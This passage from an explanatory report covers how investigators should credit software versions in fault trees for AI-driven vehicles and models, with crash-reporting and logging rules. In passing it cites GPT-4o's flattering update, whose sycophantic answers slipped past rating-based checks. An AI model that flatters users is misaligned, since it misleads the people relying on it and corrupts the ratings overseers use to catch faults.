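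Developers sometimes change how a product is used before they change its software. In 2026, after problems in freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving. NHTSA (2026) records that the company began installing a software remedy on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The restriction would have lowered the fleet's failure rate without making the software less likely to fail in a construction zone, so failure counts from those weeks contain little evidence about that weakness.

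### The selection problem

These incidents became public because something went wrong and someone noticed. They can help an analyst identify causes to include in a fault tree, such as faulty routing or an unreviewed prompt, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often updates cause harm, because that also requires a count of the updates that caused none.

OpenAI provides one of the few counts of model updates, reporting that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the flattering version was one of them and the only bad one, the observed proportion is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the count comes from a report that OpenAI wrote only because an update had failed.

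Conspicuous failures are also more likely to produce an incident report. Anyone can see that a Thai word does not belong in an English answer, or that an answer about sport should not bring up South African politics. A chatbot that starts giving slightly wrong tax advice may attract no complaints for months, because its users do not know the right answer. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded passing cars, and a district without cameras might have had as many violations but reported almost none.

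Most of the explanations for these incidents come from the companies. Anthropic states that it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did about its routing errors, and outsiders could not have reconstructed those errors from the model's answers alone. A company that finds a fault privately and fixes it in the next release may never publish anything about it.

A fix can also look better than it is when it is prompted by an unusually high count. Suppose that self-driving cars illegally pass school buses five times a term on average in each of 100 equally risky districts. By chance, the worst district will typically record about 11 violations. If that district complains and the developer installs a useless fix, the expected number in the next term is still five, less than half the previous count. Waymo found a specific fault in its software, so chance is unlikely to account for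 all of Austin's violations. But Austin drew attention because its count was high, so part of the 60 per cent fall after the fix could have happened without it.

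## Which version a retrospective fault tree should credit

Investigators draw a retrospective fault tree after an accident to explain it. By then a learned component may have run in several versions, and the tree's conclusion can depend on which version's failure rate they enter.

Suppose a car with the three-version detector hits an obstacle, and the log does not show whether the detector missed it or the brakes failed. Assume that the backup brake monitor fails to catch 1 per cent of the detector's misses, and that failed brakes cause such a collision once in a million hours:

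| Detector rate in the tree | Failures per hour | Collisions per million hours from detector misses | Chance that the detector was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Lifetime average | 0.000116 | 1.16 | 54% |
| Version 3 | 0.0005 | 5 | 83% |

An investigator who used version 2's failure rate would start with the brakes, but if version 3 was running, the detector is five times as likely as the brakes to be the cause.

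The reliability literature gives little direct guidance on which version's failure rate to use. Littlewood and colleagues and Pan and colleagues predict the next failure rather than analyze the last one. The arguments for and against each candidate rate are therefore the writer's own reasoning, not established practice.

### Four questions that need different numbers

Much of the difficulty disappears once the investigator decides what the tree is for. Suppose the collision happened under version 3 and the fleet has since moved to version 4:

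| Question | What to use | Evidence to admit |
|---|---|---|
| How likely was the failure, given what was running? | Version 3's rate in the conditions of that day | Everything known about version 3 |
| What should the operator have expected? | The estimate for version 3 at its release | Only what existed before the accident |
| Who or what introduced the fault? | A comparison of successive versions | The version history |
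| What is the risk now? | Version 4's rate | Everything, including the accident |

A tree that explains the collision needs the failure rate of the version in use, because that version missed the obstacle. It is harder to decide how narrowly to define "the conditions of that day". A frozen detector either always misses the obstacle in a particular image or never does, so a complete description of the conditions gives a probability of 0 or 1. A yearly average is too broad. In the earlier winter example, it gives a collision probability of 0.000208 per obstacle, when the probability in winter is 0.001. A reasonable compromise is to use conditions that the operator could have recognized before the trip, such as winter, darkness or a new city, and to leave out details that only the investigation revealed.

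An investigator judging the operator should ignore everything learned later. Suppose the operator expected version 3 to match version 2's 0.00002 failures per hour, and version 3 had completed 1,000 test hours without a failure. Those hours support only an upper limit of 0.003 failures per hour with 95 per cent confidence. The operator's lower figure also depended on a belief that the update had done no harm, and conservative Bayesian inference would have made that belief explicit.

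This standard can favor an operator who tests little and so never finds problems. The investigator can guard against that by recording the operator's best estimate of the failure rate together with the upper limit from the tests, which will be missing if the operator ran none.

For some vehicles, an investigator could use a regulator's dated permission as a benchmark. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) concerns vehicles exempt from some federal safety standards. The agency found that terms fixed for a vehicle's whole life could not account for driving systems that change. It now attaches to the exemption an operational authorization that is based on what the system can do at the time and can be modified later. An investigator could compare the vehicle's behaviour with the authorization in force on the day of the accident.

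To find out what introduced the fault, an investigator has to compare versions. Version 3 fails 0.00048 times an hour more often than version 2, so at least 96 per cent of its failures are new. The proportion is higher if the update also fixed some of version 2's failures. When an update lowers the overall rate, this minimum is zero and is no use to the investigator. In the earlier monitor example, errors fell from 5 to 4 per cent of inputs, yet 38 per cent of the remaining errors were new.

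The decision to keep the cars on the road depends on version 4. Version 3's rate matters to that decision only as evidence about how good the developer's releases tend to be.

### Lifetime averages and trees without numbers

A lifetime average draws on the most data and suits some purposes well, such as setting next year's insurance premium. The insurer has to cover versions that do not exist yet, and an average over past versions includes the occasional bad one.

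The lifetime average is a weak explanation of one accident because hours run on other versions can dilute it. If version 2 had run for 10,000 hours instead of 300, the average would have been 0.000029 failures per hour instead of 0.000116. Version 3 would have been just as dangerous, but its failure rate would have been 17 times the average instead of 4.3 times.

There is also a case for entering no number. The accident has happened, and the gates alone show which combinations of failures could have produced it. Readers can also mistake an invented number in the diagram for a measurement. Pan and colleagues take a similar position on incident reports that lack exposure data, using them to classify causes but not to report rates.

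Without numbers, however, the investigator cannot compare the detector and the brakes as likely causes or judge whether the backup monitor was good enough. A rough threshold is often sufficient. In the collision example, the detector is the more likely cause if the version in use missed an obstacle more than once in 10,000 hours. The investigator then only needs to establish whether the rate was above or below that threshold, and can leave the cause open if the evidence is insufficient to tell.

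### When the log does not name the version

If a failure's date and version are both missing, the investigator can divide the probability among the versions in proportion to each one's expected number of failures:

P(version v was running, given the failure) = (rate_v × hours_v) / Σ (rate × hours)

In the three-version example, the expected failures are 0.060, 0.006 and 0.050, so the shares are 52, 5 and 43 per cent. Using hours alone would give 60, 30 and 10 per cent. For a component with a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the same formula applies, with pfds in place of failure rates and demands in place of hours.

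Knowing the date of a failure narrows down which version was running, but may not identify it during a staggered rollout. In the earlier fleet example, version 3 had reached a tenth of the cars in the first week. Those cars account for 0.50 of that week's 0.68 expected failures, so there is a 74 per cent probability that a failure in an unidentified car came from version 3. In the second week, with half the cars updated, the probability is 96 per cent.

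The kind of failure also helps identify which version was responsible. Suppose cyclists at dusk make up 10 per cent of the misses by each of versions 1 and 2, but 60 per cent of those by version 3. If the car missed a cyclist at dusk, the investigator multiplies each version's expected count by its percentage, which gives 0.006, 0.0006 and 0.030. Version 3's share of the total rises from 43 to 82 per cent.

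The shares also affect how likely the failure appears. An hour picked at random from the record has an expected failure rate of 0.000116. An hour in which a failure occurred is more likely to belong to a version with a high failure rate, and weighting the three rates by 52, 5 and 43 per cent gives 0.000268, 2.3 times as much. The lower figure is right for a forecast made before the failure without knowing the version, while the higher one is the best estimate of the rate that applied when the failure happened. Since no version had either rate, it is clearer to calculate the tree once for each version and show the three results with their shares.

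All of this requires failure rates from a source other than the unlabelled failures. If the only evidence is a list of accidents that doesn't record versions, the formula can use only the hours each version ran.

### The cost of using one version's data alone

Crediting the version in use often means relying on a very short record. Suppose version 3 failed once in its 100 hours. The best estimate is 0.01 failures per hour, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.00025 to 0.056, a 220-fold range. If an investigator used those limits in the formula for sharing the probability, version 3's share would run from 28 to 99 per cent.

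Records of earlier versions can narrow the interval. Littlewood and colleagues describe a two-stage Bayesian model that assessors have advocated for safety-critical systems, including in the nuclear industry. It treats each system's failure rate as an independent draw from one distribution, whose shape is uncertain. The older systems' failures show how good the development process usually is, and the model uses this to form a starting estimate for the new system.

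As a simplified example, suppose past versions suggest that a new version's failure rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 0.0002 failures per hour. This prior has the same weight as two failures in 10,000 hours. If the new version then fails once in 100 hours, its expected rate rises to 0.0003 failures per hour, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00006 to 0.0007. The upper limit is now only 12 times the lower one.

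The narrower interval depends on the assumption that version 3 came from the same process as its predecessors and has a failure rate typical of that process. Littlewood and colleagues object that such similarity is often hard to demonstrate, especially for software. Retraining on new data or with a new reward signal could easily make this assumption false.

Allowing for even a small chance of a faulty release can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the assessor puts a 95 per cent probability on the gamma distribution and 5 per cent on a faulty release that fails 0.01 times an hour. One failure in 100 hours is 19 times as likely under the faulty release as under the gamma distribution, so observing one raises the probability of a faulty release from 5 to 50 per cent. The expected rate is then 0.005 an hour, compared with 0.0003 under the gamma distribution alone. Two assessors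 who disagreed only about this 5 per cent allowance before the accident would therefore have estimates that differ by a factor of 17 afterwards.

Past versions are most useful when the assessor has reason to think the update was ordinary. If the investigation has found an unusual change, such as a new sensor or a different training method, the wide interval from version 3's own record probably reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

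### The failure that prompted the inquiry

Nobody would have examined version 3's 100 hours if that version had not failed. That makes the estimate of 0.01 per hour too high on average, even if the counts of failures and hours are accurate.

At its true rate of 0.0005 per hour, version 3 has about a 5 per cent chance of failing within 100 hours. If investigators look only at versions that failed, every record contains at least one failure, and the average estimate is slightly above 0.01 per hour, about 20 times the true rate. Over 10,000 hours, the same selection would raise the average estimate by less than 1 per cent, because a version with this failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once in that time. The bias is therefore worst for components that change often, since each version runs for fewer hours.

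A correction has to allow for the fact that the investigator is examining this version because it failed. Every version under inquiry has failed at least once, so a single failure cannot set a lower limit on the failure rate. The absence of a second failure still sets an upper limit of about 0.045 per hour with 95 per cent confidence. Deleting the failure and treating the 100 hours as failure-free would overcorrect, giving an upper limit of 0.030 per hour.

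If a version has failed several times and the count runs from its release to the accident, a simpler correction is to leave out the last failure but keep all the hours. A version whose third failure comes after 6,000 hours then has an estimated rate of 2/6,000, or 0.00033 per hour, instead of 3/6,000, or 0.0005.

An investigator estimating the current risk should count the accident, even though it is the reason this version was examined. The investigator also has to add the records that nobody examined because nothing went wrong. If 20 similar versions, including this one, each ran for 100 hours and the accident was the only failure, their common failure rate is about 1/2,000, or 0.0005 per hour.

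In the collision example, including the accident in the detector's record can also be circular, because the investigator does not yet know whether the detector or the brakes failed. Counting the collision as a miss raises the detector's estimated failure rate, and the tree then shows the detector as the likelier cause.

### Replaying the accident on a newer version

After an accident, a developer may run the logged input through the latest version and find that it now brakes in time. This tests whether the repair works on that input, but it does not measure the new version's failure rate. One successful demand supports only an upper limit of 95 per cent on the probability of failure on demand. Even that limit assumes the demand was chosen at random, and the developer may have trained the new version on the same scene.

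If a language model picks its words partly at random, replaying one prompt many times estimates the chance that the model fails on it. If the old version fails in 30 of 100 runs and the new one in none, the improvement is real, and the new version's chance of failing on that prompt is below about 3 per cent. Neither number is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), because users rarely send that prompt.

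Variations of the accident are more informative than repeats of it. A developer could change the light, the speed and the obstacle's position in 300 simulated versions. If the new detector handles all of them, its error probability for this family of scenes is at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the scenes are a fair sample of the family. Simulation also avoids a problem with recorded video, which no longer matches what the camera would have captured once the new version brakes earlier than the old one did.

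Replays on older versions help identify which release introduced the fault. If the version from 16 releases ago passes and the accident version fails, an investigator can test the release halfway between them and repeat with the half that contains the change. Four replays identify the release. This search assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared. Retraining can make an answer wrong, then right, then wrong again, so testing all the releases is safer if they still exist.

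Before any of these tests, the investigator should replay the input on the version that failed. If the detector is deterministic and handles the image correctly in the replay, the log is incomplete, the version is wrong, or the fault was somewhere else. The investigator then can't conclude anything about the repair from the new version passing.

### Drawing the update as a branch

A fault tree that gives the detector version 3's rate shows that a bad version was running, but not why. The update can have a branch of its own. The probabilities here are invented:

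```
Bad update causes a collision
└─ AND
   ├─ Update introduces the fault    0.10
   ├─ Release test misses it         0.30
   └─ Rollback comes too late        0.095
```

The last probability depends on how long the developer takes to reverse the update. In a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a week, version 3 misses five obstacles a week and the monitor fails to catch 1 per cent of them, which gives 0.05 collisions a week. If the rollback takes two weeks, the chance of a collision before the rollback is complete is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. If it takes two days, the chance is 1.4 per cent.

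The whole branch has a probability of 0.00285 per update, or about one in 350. A developer that releases an update every two weeks would have a 7 per cent chance of such a collision each year. Two-day rollbacks would reduce this to about 1 per cent, whereas halving the number of faults that the release test misses would only halve it.

The probabilities have to be conditional on one another, as at any AND gate. A fault that the release test misses may also be hard to detect in service, especially if both checks rely on the same measure, as with the ratings of GPT-4o's flattering answers. If such faults take six weeks to reverse instead of two, the chance of a collision before the rollback rises to 26 per cent, and the yearly risk to 18 per cent.

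One advantage of this branch is that its exposure is measured in updates rather than hours. Each release adds one more trial of the developer's process, so the record does not restart with every version. The branch also draws attention to the test and the rollback, which the developer can improve without knowing why retraining went wrong.

If the tree has a separate branch for ordinary detector misses, that branch should use the rate of a sound version, because using version 3's rate there as well would count the same collisions twice.

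Customers of a hosted model need to add another basic event to their fault tree for an unannounced change by the provider. They can count only their own tests and ability to switch to another model for the two events after it.

### The records an investigator needs

The four questions require different records, and a log that contains only a model's name answers none of them. An investigator would need:

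- the full configuration behind each decision, ideally as a content hash, with the time when it was installed in that car or began to answer that customer;
- the input, internal state and random settings before the failure;
- the hours, miles or requests under each version and in each kind of condition, including those without failures;
- the release tests with their dates, and the times when the developer noticed the fault and reversed the update;
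- copies of the old versions that still run.

A retrospective fault tree may need to account for versions of stored data as well as software. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed by itself. The tree for that accident depends on which edition of the procedure was in the document store that day. For agents that keep a memory, the tree also depends on the tasks and permissions stored at the time.

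### What crash reports record about the version

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. They must report the most serious crashes within five days, and less serious crashes involving automated driving systems in the following month.

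The version is now harder to identify from these reports. An earlier NHTSA form asked for the hardware and software version numbers in use at the time. From May 2023, companies gave the system, hardware and software versions in three separate fields, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). The current order mentions only one field, the "automation feature version". It describes the content of that field as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator", and a trade name could cover many releases.

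The single field seems to have replaced the three when NHTSA shortened the form. The agency says it removed data elements that are not safety critical. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* estimates that this and other changes cut the time spent on reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

A company that learns the version after filing its report does not have to file an update for that reason alone. The order requires an updated report when there is new information about certain fields, including the damage, the airbags and the narrative, but not the version. A company that discovers an error should still contact the agency.

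Outsiders see less than the regulator does because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. The public files also give only the month of the crash, and companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage. If a developer releases a new version every fortnight and withholds the version involved in a crash, an outside analyst cannot use the date to identify it, or divide the probability among the possible versions by their failure rates and exposure. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the reporting programme but objects that companies can withhold potentially critical details.

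These gaps partly reflect the purpose of the reports. NHTSA issued the order as an enforcement tool, to learn of crashes quickly, follow them up, look for trends and open investigations. It can ask a company directly for the exact build. The records also vary. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems usually record a crash in detail, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it.

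### Software identification, recorders and logs

According to the copy on Lexploria, a legal research site, UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates requires a record of whether each update affects an approved system and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. For the update branch, that confirmation would show which test failed to detect the fault.

The same regulation uses an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. If the car does not store this number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the approval authority and do so again whenever they change. A document summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes dropping the requirement to declare every change, on the ground that another procedure already covers the versions. Even with the declarations, an investigator would need the date a particular car installed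 the update.

Event data recorders store figures such as a car's speed around the time of a crash. UN Regulation No. 160, published on EUR-Lex, excludes audio and video from its definition of event data. These data can help establish whether the car braked, but investigators cannot use them to replay the images that a camera-based detector received.

Rules for automated driving may fill part of this gap. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a new regulation for these systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. A proposed amendment to an earlier draft, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require recording images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 190 metres in seven seconds, so the recording would probably be enough to replay a missed obstacle, but not a fault that depends on something the software stored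 several minutes earlier.

The UN group responsible for these recorders said their primary objective was to monitor overall safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The group accepted that others might use the data to determine liability. An investigator who knows the system was in control knows which branch of the fault tree to follow, but the failure rate on that branch still depends on the version.

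When the European Union AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 12 will require these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The article does not expressly require a version number in each entry. The technical documentation must state the system's version and explain how it relates to previous ones. If the logs omit it, an investigator would have to match log entries to versions by date, which may be impossible during a staggered rollout. Cars are largely exempt from these duties because vehicle approval law covers them.
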